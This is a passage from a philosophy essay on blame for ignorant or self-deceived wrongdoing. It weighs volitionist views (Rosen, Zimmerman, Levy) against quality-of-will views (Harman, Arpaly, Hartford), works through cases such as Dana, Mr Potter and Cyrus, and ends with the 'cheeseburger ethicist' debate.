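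Levy's version rests on the claim that it is unfair to blame people for failing to do something unless it was reasonable to expect it of them. In *Culpable Ignorance*, Levy (2016) argues that it is reasonable to expect people to improve their knowledge only when they judge that they ought to. If nothing in a person's own beliefs gives her a reason to find out more, she could do so only by chance.

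These philosophers draw different conclusions about how often wrongdoers are to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman and Levy think that people very rarely neglect their beliefs knowingly, so most ignorant wrongdoers are blameless. Rosen thinks we should suspend judgment about who is to blame, because minds are opaque even to their owners.

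### The moral weakling

Rosen thinks we can't tell whether someone knowingly did wrong, partly because another kind of failure looks the same. The akratic person acts against her judgment but never gives it up. The "ordinary moral weakling" starts with the same judgment, but when the time comes he loses confidence in it and persuades himself that what he would rather do is at least as reasonable. Rosen calls this "ordinary weakness of will", which is confusing because Aristotle's weak-willed man still thinks he is doing wrong.

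A weak-willed person who persuades himself that an act is right because he wants to do it is rationalising. By the time he acts, he no longer thinks he is doing wrong, so volitionists excuse him unless his ignorance is his own fault. It would be his fault if he knew he was reasoning badly and carried on. If Dana thought "I'm only making excuses" while she was making them, volitionists can blame her for that and therefore for keeping the money. But she probably had no such thought, since people who rationalise usually believe they are weighing up the reasons. In that case, her successful rationalisation excuses the theft, while the other Dana, who took the same money from the same man but was honest with herself about it, is fully to blame.

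Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont, explained in court this way why he had falsified data. According to FitzPatrick, he said that altering the data had come to seem right to him because people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries. He hid what he did, which suggests that he knew it was wrong, but FitzPatrick notes that he may have hidden it only because he knew that others would disapprove. If Poehlman was telling the truth, and never knowingly let his judgment slip, volitionists have to excuse him.

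This view seems to reward people for deceiving themselves. A volitionist can reply that anyone who rationalises to avoid blame knows what he is doing and is blameworthy for it. This is a fair answer, but most people who rationalise don't do so deliberately, and it doesn't cover them.

Another way to avoid the result is to drop the requirement that the wrongdoer consciously think the act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Susan, whose libertarian friends tell her that the government is illegitimate and that she needn't pay her taxes. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she wants to fit in, so she concludes that she shouldn't pay. Unconsciously, she still believes that she should. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji uses self-deception of this kind to argue that an unconscious belief is enough for blame. His argument resembles Butler's claim that self-deceivers always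 have an implicit suspicion, and it has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover someone who has really changed her mind and no longer holds the belief.

Volitionism doesn't always condemn the candid wrongdoer either. In Rosen's 1999 notes, a woman called Bonnie takes a taxi that has stopped for a parent with two children in the rain. She later says that she knew she had no right to it, but was in a hurry and didn't much care. Rosen suggests that she was ignorant too, because she knew the act was wrong but not how much that mattered. The same would be true of the candid Dana if she calmly decided that nineteen dollars was worth more to her than honesty, and of Henry if he thought that the inconvenience of living without slaves outweighed the wrong of keeping them. Both would be blameworthy for acting against their own overall judgment, but not for having a judgment that put themselves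 first. On this view, then, admitting that an act is wrong isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who came to volitionism because knowing that an act is wrong seemed to make a person blameworthy, since most people would blame Bonnie for her indifference.

FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to recognise akrasia. He says that when he eats a third helping of Belgian chocolate ice cream in a week, he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't. People who feel guilty during an act usually think it is wrong, and some admit afterwards that they thought so, even though pleading confusion would be less embarrassing. This evidence is good enough for ordinary purposes, though it can mislead because guilt sometimes outlives the belief that caused it. If FitzPatrick is right, Rosen's argument gives us no reason to suspend judgment about everybody,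 though it still excuses any wrongdoer who never knowingly did wrong.

### Doubt and affected ignorance

A person can fail to know that an act is wrong without believing that it is all right. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, describes Douglas, who wants to kill a pig for dinner. He wonders whether pigs matter enough morally to make this wrong, thinks hard about it, and can't decide. He has plenty of other food, but he likes pork, so he kills the pig. Guerrero asks readers to suppose that killing it is in fact wrong. Douglas's ignorance is not his fault, since the question is difficult and he made a proper effort to answer it, but he is still to blame because he knew he hadn't settled whether killing the pig was wrong.

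In Harman's example, Alice puts white powder in Bob's coffee, thinking it is as likely as not to be cyanide. She doesn't know that it is, but people would blame her without first asking how she came to be unsure. According to Harman, Rosen conceded this in a later paper. Harman concludes that if anything excuses Anne, it is her false belief and not mere ignorance. This affects the surgeon too, because she didn't falsely believe that she could skip the chart. If asked, she would have said that she should check it. Harman claims only that Rosen's argument fails to show that the surgeon is blameless, not that she is to blame.

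Many people who rationalise only half believe their own excuses. If Dana tells herself that keeping the change is probably fine, she knows she is taking a risk at someone else's expense. Volitionists can accommodate such cases with a small change to their view, by saying that blame requires awareness that an act might well be wrong, rather than knowledge that it is. This makes more people blameworthy, but a rationaliser who has fully convinced herself still isn't to blame.

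Guerrero also thinks that the ancient slaveholder was to blame for his ignorance. How carefully people must inquire depends on what they are about to do. If Jack is counting the town's residents, he can knock on the door of an abandoned house, call out and move on. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she should check every room. Someone who beats people and sells their children has at least as much reason to ask whether this is permissible. Mason replies that this is ambiguous. If the duty to inquire grows only when a person believes that the stakes are high, Guerrero agrees with Rosen. If it grows whether or not the person realises that the stakes are high, the slaveholder may be blamelessly unaware of the duty. But he didn't need any moral theory to notice that the people he beat were suffering, and their suffering gave him something to ask about.

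Michele Moody-Adams raised a different doubt about innocent slaveholders in 1994, ten years before Rosen's article. She argued that much of what looks like innocent ignorance in past societies is affected ignorance, Thomas Aquinas's term for choosing not to know something in order to have an excuse. A whole privileged group can do this together, avoiding information and conversations that would show them a practice is wrong because they profit from it. According to Guerrero, she points out that most of the evidence that the ancient Greeks never questioned slavery comes from texts by people with an interest in keeping it. Aristotle mentioned in the *Politics* that some people thought slavery was contrary to nature.

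Mason gives modern examples, such as the chief executive who says "bring me the profits, don't tell me how you got them" and the newspaper editor who doesn't want to hear whether his reporters are hacking phones. She calls this "bleary eyed" akrasia, because such people know at some level what they are doing. Calhoun's speech against the abolitionists' petitions fits the pattern, because he knew that there were arguments against slavery and tried to keep them from being heard.

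Rosen can agree with Moody-Adams about anyone who knows that he is avoiding the truth, since he is failing knowingly. He would disagree with her about people who avoid it without realising. Harman thinks they may still be blameworthy, but expects Rosen to answer that their beliefs merely happened to them. FitzPatrick objects that Moody-Adams stretches the term "affected ignorance" to cover people who are simply too sure of themselves and never chose ignorance. Group ignorance also passes down to people who had no part in creating it. A planter who keeps abolitionist pamphlets out of the county is affectedly ignorant, but his ten-year-old son, who has never seen one, is not. The son may become so if he grows up and finds reasons not to read them.

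### Mr Potter

FitzPatrick's main example is Mr Potter, the rich businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life* who wants to close the savings and loan that serves the town's poorer families. FitzPatrick imagines that Potter sincerely thinks his methods are aggressive but permissible, when they are really ruthless. Potter dismisses his critics as naive or socialist because he is arrogant and complacent, not because he is hiding from the truth, and it has never struck him that he handles his moral beliefs badly. So he has never knowingly done wrong, and by Rosen's argument he is blameless.

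FitzPatrick thinks Potter is plainly to blame, because it was reasonable to expect him to do better. Potter is intelligent and well educated, and for years he has lived in the same town as the Baileys, who run the savings and loan and disagree with him. He also knows how to test a belief. He would never buy shares on the advice of a single firm with a stake in the sale, yet he takes his moral views from men at his club who are rich like him. FitzPatrick concludes that ignorance is culpable if it was reasonable to expect the person to correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed to, either knowingly or through culpable vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. This standard still excuses people whom nobody could reasonably expect to know better, such as victims of extreme indoctrination.

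According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Levy answers that Potter doesn't recognise his own arrogance. To him, his critics are talking nonsense, and nobody has a duty to study nonsense. To start taking them seriously, he would have to do something that seems pointless to him. Levy accepts that Potter has these vices, but thinks it unreasonable to expect him to act against them when nothing in his own outlook gives him a reason to.

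Philip Robichaud disagrees. In *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia*, he argues that people can be rationally capable of meeting a duty to inquire without judging that they must. It may be enough that they see a good reason to inquire, even if they don't think it decisive. Potter might see a good reason to hear George Bailey out and still decide that other things matter more. If so, he was rationally capable of listening, and it is fair to blame him for not doing so.

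Harman instead objects that the vices FitzPatrick lists leave out too many people who are to blame. She describes a businessman whose brother calls his practices ruthless. This bothers him, so he discusses it at length with his brother and others, and decides that the economy does better when companies maximise profits. He hasn't been lazy or closed-minded, but he still reaches the wrong answer. Harman thinks he is to blame anyway. She holds that people ought to believe the moral truth about what they are doing, and suggests that those who don't may care too little about what matters morally.

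Levy's defence works less well for Dana than for Potter, who would have to take seriously people he thinks are fools. Dana only has to imagine someone else pocketing the nineteen dollars, and she already has a view about that. Levy could say that Dana sees no need for the comparison because her excuses make her own case look different to her. But Dana is relying on those excuses to show that she may keep the money, so an obvious question is whether they would work for anyone else. It seems reasonable to expect her to ask it, even if she never knew that she was reasoning badly.

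### Knowing wrong under duress

Volitionists think knowledge is necessary for blame, but it may not be sufficient. In *Symposium III* (Rosen and Baron 2014), Rosen discussed a real soldier whose comrades forced him at gunpoint to take part in a massacre of civilians. A man in that position can know that the killing is wrong and do it anyway to save his life. Rosen thought that he may not be blameworthy, and explained this by the quality of his will, meaning the concern or disregard for others that his act expresses. Someone who kills only because he will otherwise die may still care enough about the people he kills.

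This doesn't contradict the regress argument, because Rosen could hold that blame requires both knowledge and a lack of concern. But if lack of concern helps explain why someone is to blame, it is harder to see why knowledge should also be necessary. Potter and Bonnie both show very little concern for other people, yet on Rosen's earlier account both may have an excuse. Mason thinks a person must have known better to be blameworthy in the ordinary sense, but that people whose moral ignorance is itself a form of bad will are blameworthy in a second sense.

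### The comparison with criminal law

Criminal law seems to support the idea that knowing wrongdoing is worse. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, treats acting purposely as most serious, followed by acting knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Someone who knowingly kills another person commits murder. Someone who causes a death by recklessly ignoring a risk usually commits manslaughter, and someone who causes a death by failing to notice a risk they should have noticed commits negligent homicide, which carries a lighter sentence.

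But the Code's ranking mainly concerns knowledge of facts, such as whether the gun is loaded or the victim will die. A man who kills his sister because he believes that family honour requires it has killed her knowingly, and his belief that he was doing right is no defence. Prosecutors don't ordinarily have to prove that a defendant knew the act was a crime, let alone that he thought it immoral. Rosen and Zimmerman would ask about the killer's moral beliefs before blaming him.

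The doctrine of wilful blindness has the same limit. If a courier is paid far too much to drive a car across a border, suspects that there are drugs in the boot, and takes care not to look, courts can treat him as if he knew. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must deliberately avoid learning it. Butler's man with the unopened accounts fits this description. But the doctrine applies to avoiding facts, such as what is in the boot, and doesn't extend to someone who avoids thinking about whether smuggling is wrong. The Code also makes an exception for a person who actually believes that the fact doesn't exist. A courier who has convinced himself that the boot is empty therefore doesn't count as knowing, though he may still be reckless or negligent.

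Not knowing that an act is illegal is sometimes an excuse. The Code allows a defence for people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong. In American tax cases, an honest misunderstanding of what the law requires can be a defence even if it is unreasonable. Susan, however, couldn't use that defence merely because she thought the government illegitimate. In cases like Dana's, keeping money handed over by mistake can be theft under the Code, but not if the person who keeps it honestly believes that she has a legal right to it. "Everybody keeps the extra" isn't a belief of that kind. Rosen points to the traditional tests for insanity, which excuse some defendants who didn't know that what they did was wrong, but only if mental illness was the cause.

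The law agrees with volitionists about many mistakes of fact, but mostly disagrees with them about mistakes of right and wrong, the kind that rationalisers make. This doesn't refute volitionism, because lawmakers have practical reasons to refuse the excuse. Anyone can claim not to have known the law, and prosecutors would find it hard to prove otherwise. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak wrote a book arguing that the law should move closer to volitionism by excusing ignorance of the law more often. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* (Husak 2025), he criticises a rival theory of culpability because it gives no weight to whether the offender knew that the act was wrong.

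## The view that concern for others counts, and awareness only as a sign of it

In his worst act in the film, Mr Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping the loss will close the savings and loan and get Bailey prosecuted for fraud. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, agrees with Levy that nobody could reasonably expect a man like Potter to recognise his own faults, but thinks Bailey can justifiably resent him anyway, because Potter hurt him on purpose and for gain. Resentment would be inappropriate if someone had forced Potter to keep the money or if he had thought he was helping, but Potter's belief that his conduct is permissible is not enough to make it so.

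Talbert's argument relies on a quality-of-will theory of blame. Such theories hold that a wrong act is blameworthy because it expresses disregard for others, whether or not the person thinks the act is wrong. Mistakes of fact often excuse people because they change what an act expresses. Anne, for example, thought the cyanide was sugar, so she showed no disregard for Bill. A mistake about right and wrong usually doesn't change the disregard that an act expresses.

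Philosophers who hold this view distinguish wanting to do the right thing, whatever that is (*de dicto* concern), from caring about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as other people's suffering (*de re* concern). Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, treat *de re* concern as central to blame. They argue that if a man who extorts money from vulnerable people were to blame only if he regarded extortion as immoral, the label "immoral" would matter more morally than the people he robs.

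They also question Rosen's claim that it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly sees no compelling moral reason to refrain. A gambler who thinks a win is due on the next spin may see no reason to doubt it, but people fault her for believing it. They ask why, if that is fair, a similar failure to see a reason should excuse an action. Rosen could answer that calling someone's reasoning bad is much milder than resenting her, so it needs less justification.

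### Harman on caring and believing

Harman bases a theory of blame on her claim that people ought to believe the moral truth about what they are doing. She thinks they are often to blame for failing to, even if they thought carefully and had no motive for getting it wrong. In one of her examples, a man from a Mafia family has grown up believing that he owes his own people everything and outsiders nothing. He kills a shop owner who won't pay for protection. He knows that other people think this is wrong, but believes they have fallen for a false idea of their duties.

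Rosen could blame this man only if he found an earlier fault. Harman thinks the belief and the killing are each blameworthy in their own right, for similar reasons. She suggests explaining this with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's formula that an act is blameworthy if it results from caring too little about what matters morally. Harman extends the formula to beliefs. She says that believing something is wrong because it hurts people is a way of caring about whether it hurts them. So the man's belief that he may kill the shop owner is itself a failure to care enough about the shop owner's life. She makes an exception for moral mistakes that follow from blameless factual mistakes, since these show no lack of concern.

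Harman's main defence of the theory uses Anne's case again. Rosen thinks Anne's false belief excuses her, but Harman thinks Anne is blameless because she knows nothing that could make her blameworthy. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, or even risking it. The ancient slaveholder, by contrast, knows that he is enslaving someone, and Harman thinks this is enough to blame him, whatever he believes about the morality of slavery. Other beliefs can affect blame. A man who knowingly pushes someone to the ground may be blameless if he believes it is the only way to save that person's life. By this standard, rationalising doesn't excuse Dana, because she knows that the newspaper seller gave her nineteen dollars too much by mistake and that she is keeping it.

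If Harman is right about Anne, Rosen can't argue from innocent poisoners to innocent slaveholders. But he can still deny that knowing one is enslaving someone is enough for blame, and Harman says she is proposing her theory rather than arguing for it independently. She also accepts that, on her theory, the Mafia son would be to blame even if his upbringing had given him good grounds for his beliefs. Volitionists will think this unfair, but she would call him unlucky to have become, in some respects, a bad person.

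Her link between believing and caring doesn't always hold. Arpaly, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, gives the example of the belief that masturbation is wrong, which was once nearly universal in many places and led to cruelty to children. It is hard to see what most people stood to gain from it. They believed it because their elders taught it to them and they never heard anyone doubt it. Arpaly calls this honest ignorance and compares it to the calculus mistakes that students make however much they want to pass. In her view, even honest moral ignorance doesn't excuse a wrong act, but it needn't be a sign that the person cares too little.

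Rationalisers are not honestly ignorant in Arpaly's sense. She calls a belief dishonest when the person wouldn't have held it if they had cared about the right things. She recalls a man who said he didn't believe that catcalls upset women, because no study had shown it. Another man asked him whether we need a study to show that men dislike being punched in the face. The first man would already have noticed that catcalls upset women if he had been less keen on catcalling or more concerned about women.

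### Cyrus and Maxine

Arguments about ignorant wrongdoers such as Potter tend to end in stalemate, because each side finds its own verdict on their blameworthiness obvious. In *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness*, Hartford (2020) tries to break the stalemate by considering people who know they are doing wrong. She asks whether this knowledge makes them more blameworthy than someone who does the same thing in ignorance. In her first example, she assumes for the sake of argument that eating meat is wrong.

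Cyrus thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer and die for a trivial improvement to a meal. He has tried several times to become vegan, without lasting success. He stayed vegetarian for considerably longer, but he has lapsed from that too, and he doesn't make excuses for it. At his aunt's house one Sunday, he serves himself some of her beef bourguignon, fully aware that he shouldn't. Maxine has seen the same evidence as Cyrus. She finds every argument for eating meat convincing and every argument against it silly because she doesn't want to change her habits, though she doesn't realise that this is why. She eats beef bourguignon that Sunday too, and leaves the potatoes because her only worry is carbs.

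Hartford stipulates that Maxine never knowingly neglected the question, so volitionists have to blame Cyrus and excuse Maxine. Hartford thinks there is a strong case that Cyrus is less blameworthy than Maxine, since he noticed a wrong that most people around him ignore and saw through excuses that would have suited him. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that he isn't more blameworthy than Maxine.

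She then imagines Cyrus changing. After many such meals he thinks about the animals less and less. He starts telling himself that meat is a collective action problem, so his own lunch makes no difference and he has no individual obligation to abstain. He manages to ignore the good replies to this argument because believing it lets him enjoy his food. Before long he eats meat as comfortably as Maxine does. Hartford finds it plausible that he becomes more blameworthy as he changes. Volitionists have to say that he was to blame for each meal until he believed his excuse, and was suddenly blameless after that.

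As with Dana, they can avoid this verdict only if Cyrus noticed that he was avoiding the replies. If he didn't notice, they must say that he went from blameworthy to blameless just by talking himself out of minding, which is very hard to accept. The excuse is a serious argument, and even someone who doesn't like beef might accept it. But Cyrus accepted it for the sake of his lunch and avoided hearing the other side, and that counts against him.

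Hartford gives two more pairs. Ray and Jay each flirt at length with someone at a conference and don't mention that they are married. Jay thinks this is harmless, and that his wife has left him no choice by giving him too little attention. Ray thinks he is betraying his wife, and that the problems in their marriage don't justify it. Hartford suggests that Ray's wife might take some comfort in knowing that he at least knew it was wrong, but Jay's wife could hardly console herself that "at least he believed I deserved it". The third pair are seniors at a boys' boarding school where the older boys beat and sexually humiliate new arrivals. Jack thinks this is barbaric but joins in because he is afraid of mockery. George has looked forward to it all year and thinks it will turn the new boys into real men.

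These pairs are less decisive than they look because they differ in more than awareness. George enjoys cruelty and Jack is afraid, so most people would blame George more even if he too knew it was wrong. Cyrus has repeatedly tried to stop eating meat, and Maxine has never tried. Some ordinary opinion also goes against Hartford, who mentions experiments in which people blamed someone who chose to stay ignorant less than someone who knowingly did the same wrong. But she claims that awareness often comes with moral concern, and that volitionists leave this out, so she doesn't need awareness to count in anyone's favour by itself.

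### How much of a person an act represents

Hartford explains her verdict on Cyrus partly with an idea from Holly Smith's *Non-Tracing Cases of Culpable Ignorance* (2011). Smith holds that a person is blameworthy for an act only if the motives behind it represent well enough all their attitudes towards it, or their "full moral personality". She applies the same test to involuntary reactions. A woman who has thought about racism and rejected it feels a pang of dismay on learning that her new dentist is African-American. Smith doesn't blame her for the pang, because it doesn't reflect her psychology as a whole. She does blame a confirmed racist for the same pang, since he has thought about his racism and, for bad reasons, kept it.

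Hartford thinks Maxine's lunch represents her better than Cyrus's represents him, because much of her moral personality went into keeping her comfortable, while much of his went into seeing past easy justifications. When Cyrus starts to believe his excuse, what he does represents him more fully.

But Smith's idea can also support the opposite verdict. She is reluctant to blame people for split-second decisions, such as a soldier's decision to shoot at a sudden threat, because most of their motives never come into play. Cyrus's concern for animals, however, was fully active when he picked up the serving spoon, and his appetite outweighed it. Levy, whom Hartford quotes, argues that conscious deliberation lets every part of the mind contribute to a decision, so that the decision reflects the whole person. By that reasoning, Cyrus's choice of lunch represents him very well. Hartford acknowledges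 that Smith might not share her conclusions, and Smith concluded that people are rarely blameworthy for an act when an objectionable attitude has merely kept them from noticing something.

Hartford could rely instead on a related theory that she also cites, by Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On their theory, a person is more to blame for a bad act when the motives behind it fit better with the rest of their personality. Cyrus's appetite for beef conflicts with much of what he values, and Maxine's doesn't. This theory suits Hartford's purpose better, though onlookers may be too ready to decide that the conscientious part of Cyrus is the real one. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker describe studies by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and colleagues which suggest that people typically see good actions as coming from someone's true self, and bad actions from something outside it. Anyone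 who judged Cyrus by what he eats might form a different view of who he really is.

### Whether Maxine is reprehensible but not blameworthy

Volitionists can agree that Maxine compares badly with Cyrus and still not blame her. As Hartford explains, Zimmerman treats blameworthiness as only one of several kinds of moral assessment. Zimmerman can therefore say that Maxine is more reprehensible than Cyrus, and that Cyrus is in many ways admirable, even though only Cyrus is to blame.

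Both sides take a blameworthy person to be someone who deserves resentment or indignation, so Zimmerman's "reprehensible" doesn't mean what Hartford means by "blameworthy", and the dispute isn't only about words. They disagree about whether Jay's wife would be making a mistake if she resented him. Zimmerman would have to say that she would, and that Ray's wife wouldn't be if she resented Ray. Hartford thinks Jay's wife has at least as much right to resent her husband as Ray's wife has. On Zimmerman's view, Jay's wife may think very badly of Jay so long as she doesn't hold what he did against him. Few people could do the first without the second, and it isn't clear why she should try.

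Zimmerman accepts conclusions that most people reject. Zimmerman (2002), in *Controlling Ignorance: A Bitter Truth*, began by saying that Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, was not to blame for the people he had killed there. He said the same of Adolf Eichmann, and of William Calley, who led the massacre at My Lai. He called these claims startling. Robichaud (2025), in a review of Zimmerman's 2022 book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, reports that Zimmerman still traces all blameworthiness to wrongs that people committed knowingly.

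Hartford points out that in her cases volitionism encourages people to blame others too readily, although part of its appeal is that it seems to restrain them from doing so. People with high moral standards fall short of them more often and are more likely to realise it, so volitionists blame them most, while excusing people who wrongly think they are already good enough. A volitionist could say that blame is a kind of compliment, because it treats someone as able to take responsibility, but Hartford replies that nobody is trying to earn that compliment.

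### The callous knower

Awareness doesn't always come with regret. Suppose Potter realises that his methods are ruthless and carries on because they pay. Hartford thinks volitionists are right to blame this Potter, and that quality-of-will theorists can explain why by saying that his knowledge makes his indifference worse. Quality-of-will theorists can also blame Bonnie, who took the family's taxi, for her indifference, which Rosen had trouble doing.

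It is hard to say why the knowing Potter is worse than the ignorant one. Neither of them cares about the town's poorer families. The knowing Potter is also indifferent to the fact that he is doing wrong, but this is *de dicto* indifference, which matters less on this view. Alvarez and Littlejohn leave open whether such indifference can add to a person's blame. If, as Harman suggests, believing that an act is wrong because it hurts people is a way of caring about them, then the knowing Potter seems to care slightly more than the ignorant one, and should be slightly less blameworthy.

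A defender of the view might reply that Potter knows only what other people would call his methods, and has never understood why. A better reply is that his knowledge is evidence that he doesn't care about others. The ignorant Potter might be confused, and might stop if someone made him understand. The knowing Potter already understands, so there is no such hope for him. This would explain why "he knew it was wrong" sounds so damning, without making knowledge a fault in its own right.

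The Dana who thinks "this is stealing, and I'm doing it anyway" is more like this Potter than like Cyrus. She shows no regret and has made no effort to be honest, so Hartford's argument gives no reason to think better of her than of the Dana who rationalises. It may even favour the second Dana, since her need for an excuse suggests that something bothered her. Someone who cared nothing for animals wouldn't need to find the case against eating them silly, and the same goes for Maxine. But Dana may have been bothered by the seller's loss or by the threat to her opinion of herself, and only the first would be concern for him.

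### Guilt that changes nothing

The same doubt arises about Cyrus. Hartford based him on the American poet Cyrus Console, who wrote about his own lapse from vegetarianism. Console described "an ocean of suffering" that he added to with each meal and no longer tried to reduce. He said he sometimes suspected that this would be his life's great moral failing, but "without allowing myself to investigate the suspicion". His awareness is obviously painful, yet he avoids examining his suspicion, just as Butler's ruined man avoided looking at his accounts.

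Guilt can be concern for the victim or discomfort about oneself, and both give a person a motive to stop. An excuse relieves discomfort as well as stopping would, but it does nothing for the animals, so someone worried about the animals has no reason to welcome it. When Cyrus accepts the collective-action argument and relaxes, he gives us some reason to think that much of his earlier guilt was discomfort. Hartford could say instead that he once had real concern and lost it, and her story fits both explanations.

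We can also judge a person's concern by what they do when doing better would require little sacrifice. Ray could mention his wife in his next sentence, which is much easier than giving up meat for life. If he feels guilty but keeps flirting, his guilt doesn't help his wife, who doesn't know about it. Patrick Henry would have had to give up a great deal to free everyone he held. Keeping Pedro near his children would have required a much smaller sacrifice, but Henry gave him away. None of this proves that Ray and Henry felt no concern. But on a quality-of-will theory, the strength of the concern matters, and concern too weak to change what they did even when little was at stake can't reduce their blame by much.

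### Wrongs that everybody commits

Cyrus also gets credit for being ahead of his time, which raises the question of how far to judge people by the standards around them. Arpaly describes Vera, a vegan who thinks everyone should be vegan. Most of Vera's friends eat animal products, and she thinks most of them know they shouldn't but aren't willing to give up their favourite foods. Volitionists would consider these friends clearly blameworthy, yet Vera isn't angry with them and doesn't treat them as she would treat thieves. So ignorance can't fully explain why people are lenient about the common wrongs of their own or an earlier time.

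Arpaly offers two possible explanations. The first is that people judge one another against what she calls a replacement moral agent. She takes the idea from baseball, where statisticians compare a player with the sort of player a team could easily hire instead. The average diner doesn't worry about animals at all, so by this measure Cyrus does well and Maxine does no worse than average. A quality-of-will theorist could incorporate this by saying that people are more blameworthy for an act if it shows more ill will or indifference than an average person has.

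Her other explanation is that common wrongs are just as blameworthy as rare ones, but people find it hard to stay angry about them. Displeasure depends on what people are used to. A traveller who always sleeps in luxury will dislike a hotel bed that a poorer traveller enjoys. Vera is used to people who eat meat, so their dinners don't upset her, and she may mistake her lack of anger for a sign that they aren't to blame.

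Arpaly leaves both explanations open, but the second is easier to accept. If the first were right, a slaveholder would become less blameworthy whenever his neighbours bought slaves too. The right comparison group is also unclear. Arpaly imagines a father who does more of the tedious work of raising children than other fathers do, but much less than his wife. He looks good compared with other fathers but bad compared with parents in general. Similarly, Henry looks better than Calhoun but much worse than Pleasants. Henry's admission that slavery was wrong didn't set him apart even by his own account, since he told Pleasants that every thinking, honest man rejected it in theory.

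## The view that an admitted inconsistency can be acceptable

Cyrus felt guilty about eating beef, but people can admit the same fault cheerfully. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has imagined several versions of an ethics professor who does. He calls one Diane in Schwitzgebel (2023), *Does It Matter If Ethicists Walk the Walk?* She teaches her students the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments for vegetarianism and tells them that the arguments are sound and that vegetarianism is morally required. Then she announces that she is off to the cafeteria for a delicious cheeseburger.

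Schwitzgebel doesn't think this "cheeseburger ethicist" is straightforwardly a hypocrite, because she hides nothing. Another professor might reject morality, saying "so much the worse for ethics" and holding that she has better reasons, all things considered, to eat the burger. Diane instead seems to believe that, all things considered, she and her students should all give up meat, but she doesn't give it up. This is weakness of will by the usual definition, though she doesn't seem to be struggling.

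### What can be said for Diane

The German ethicist Max Scheler was notorious for predatory affairs with students. When an admirer asked how this fitted with his inspiring books, he reportedly replied that the sign pointing to Boston doesn't have to go there. Schwitzgebel finds the answer disappointing, but he sees some merit in keeping an ethicist's work separate from her life. If he had to act on every argument he accepted, he would badly want to find a flaw in an argument against luxuries, because accepting it would threaten his children's college fund. Diane can accept whatever conclusion the arguments about meat support because it won't affect what she eats.

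Schwitzgebel argues in *One Reason to Walk the Walk* (2023) that this separation has a drawback, because people who don't try to live by a principle never find out what it requires of them. "Kindness is everything" sounds clear until a teacher has to decide whether to give a weak student the C-minus he deserves. Diane has an opinion about vegetarianism but has never had to work out what to do at her mother-in-law's table.

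Another defence of Diane compares her with people who change their minds. Véliz (2015), in *On holding ethicists to higher moral standards*, imagines an ethicist, a logician and a businessman who take a course on the ethics of food. All three conclude that eating meat is wrong and become vegetarians, but a year later they are eating it again. The logician and the businessman now say that eating meat is fine, while the ethicist still says it is wrong. If we blame the ethicist more because he acts against his convictions, his easiest way to escape blame is to drop them. Véliz concludes that failing to live up to one's standards is bad, but changing them to match one's conduct is worse.

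Her argument gives people a good reason not to punish candour. It is weaker on who deserves blame, since a verdict can be correct even if it has bad effects. One of her readers doubted that such an ethicist believes what he says, because someone who defends veganism in print but regularly eats meat probably isn't convinced. Another replied that he may be sincere and want to do right, but have stronger motives not to. That seems true of many lapses, though it is harder to believe of someone who never tries.

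### Chappell's confession

Richard Yetter Chappell is a real cheeseburger ethicist. He is a utilitarian, meaning that he thinks people should do whatever produces the most good overall, and readers often assume that he must be vegan. In Chappell's *Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist*, he agrees that he should be, and says that he isn't. He does give a substantial part of his income to charity. He argues that two claims are consistent:

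1. Buying meat is unjustified, because the interests of farmed animals plainly outweigh people's interest in eating them.
2. It would be a greater mistake to spend effort on correcting this fault if the same effort could do far more good elsewhere, for instance by giving more to effective charities.

He compares eating an occasional burger to staying up too late playing computer games. He knows this is irrational, but thinks it would also be irrational to work hard to cure himself of an occasional minor error. He says something can be "clearly unjustifiable, and yet not a big deal". He doesn't extend this to factory farming as a whole, which he calls an abomination and has given more than $10,000 to oppose.

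Chappell still admits that buying meat is wrong, despite his claim about effort. This distinguishes his view from moral offsetting, on which a good deed makes a bad one permissible. In *Buying your way out of personal ethics*, escapealert (2025) attacked offsetting on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. escapealert argued that, by the logic of offsetting, someone who saved two lives with a $10,000 donation could take one life for convenience. Chappell replied in the same discussion that his argument doesn't work this way, because buying the burger remains a mistake however much he gives.

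His argument assumes that buying meat and failing to donate are faults of the same general kind, so that a person can sensibly ask which to work on. One reader objected that buying meat is a lot like buying videos of puppies being tortured from the people who torture them. Few of us would tell someone who buys such videos to keep buying them and concentrate on his donations. Someone who thinks harming is much worse than failing to help will want Chappell to stop buying meat first and give more afterwards. Chappell, as a utilitarian, has little reason to accept that order.

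Chappell's defence of honesty is the part of his essay most relevant to rationalisation. He thinks many people can't resist bending their moral theories until the theories imply that they have most reason to do whatever they already do. He says this conclusion is "pure nonsense" when stated openly. The temptation comes partly from the idea that every unjustified act is serious. People who believe this must either change many habits or find excuses for them, whereas someone who can admit without feeling disgraced that an act wasn't justified doesn't need the excuses.

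He also urges readers not to let discomfort about eating meat delude them into believing that animals don't matter. This is a strong point, because that belief affects much more than what a person eats. Maxine, who finds every argument against eating meat silly, has no reason to support cage-free campaigns or vote for animal welfare laws, while Chappell, who eats the same food, still has reason to do both. Butler similarly complained that self-deceit damages the judgment a person relies on for everything else.

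### An example with invented numbers

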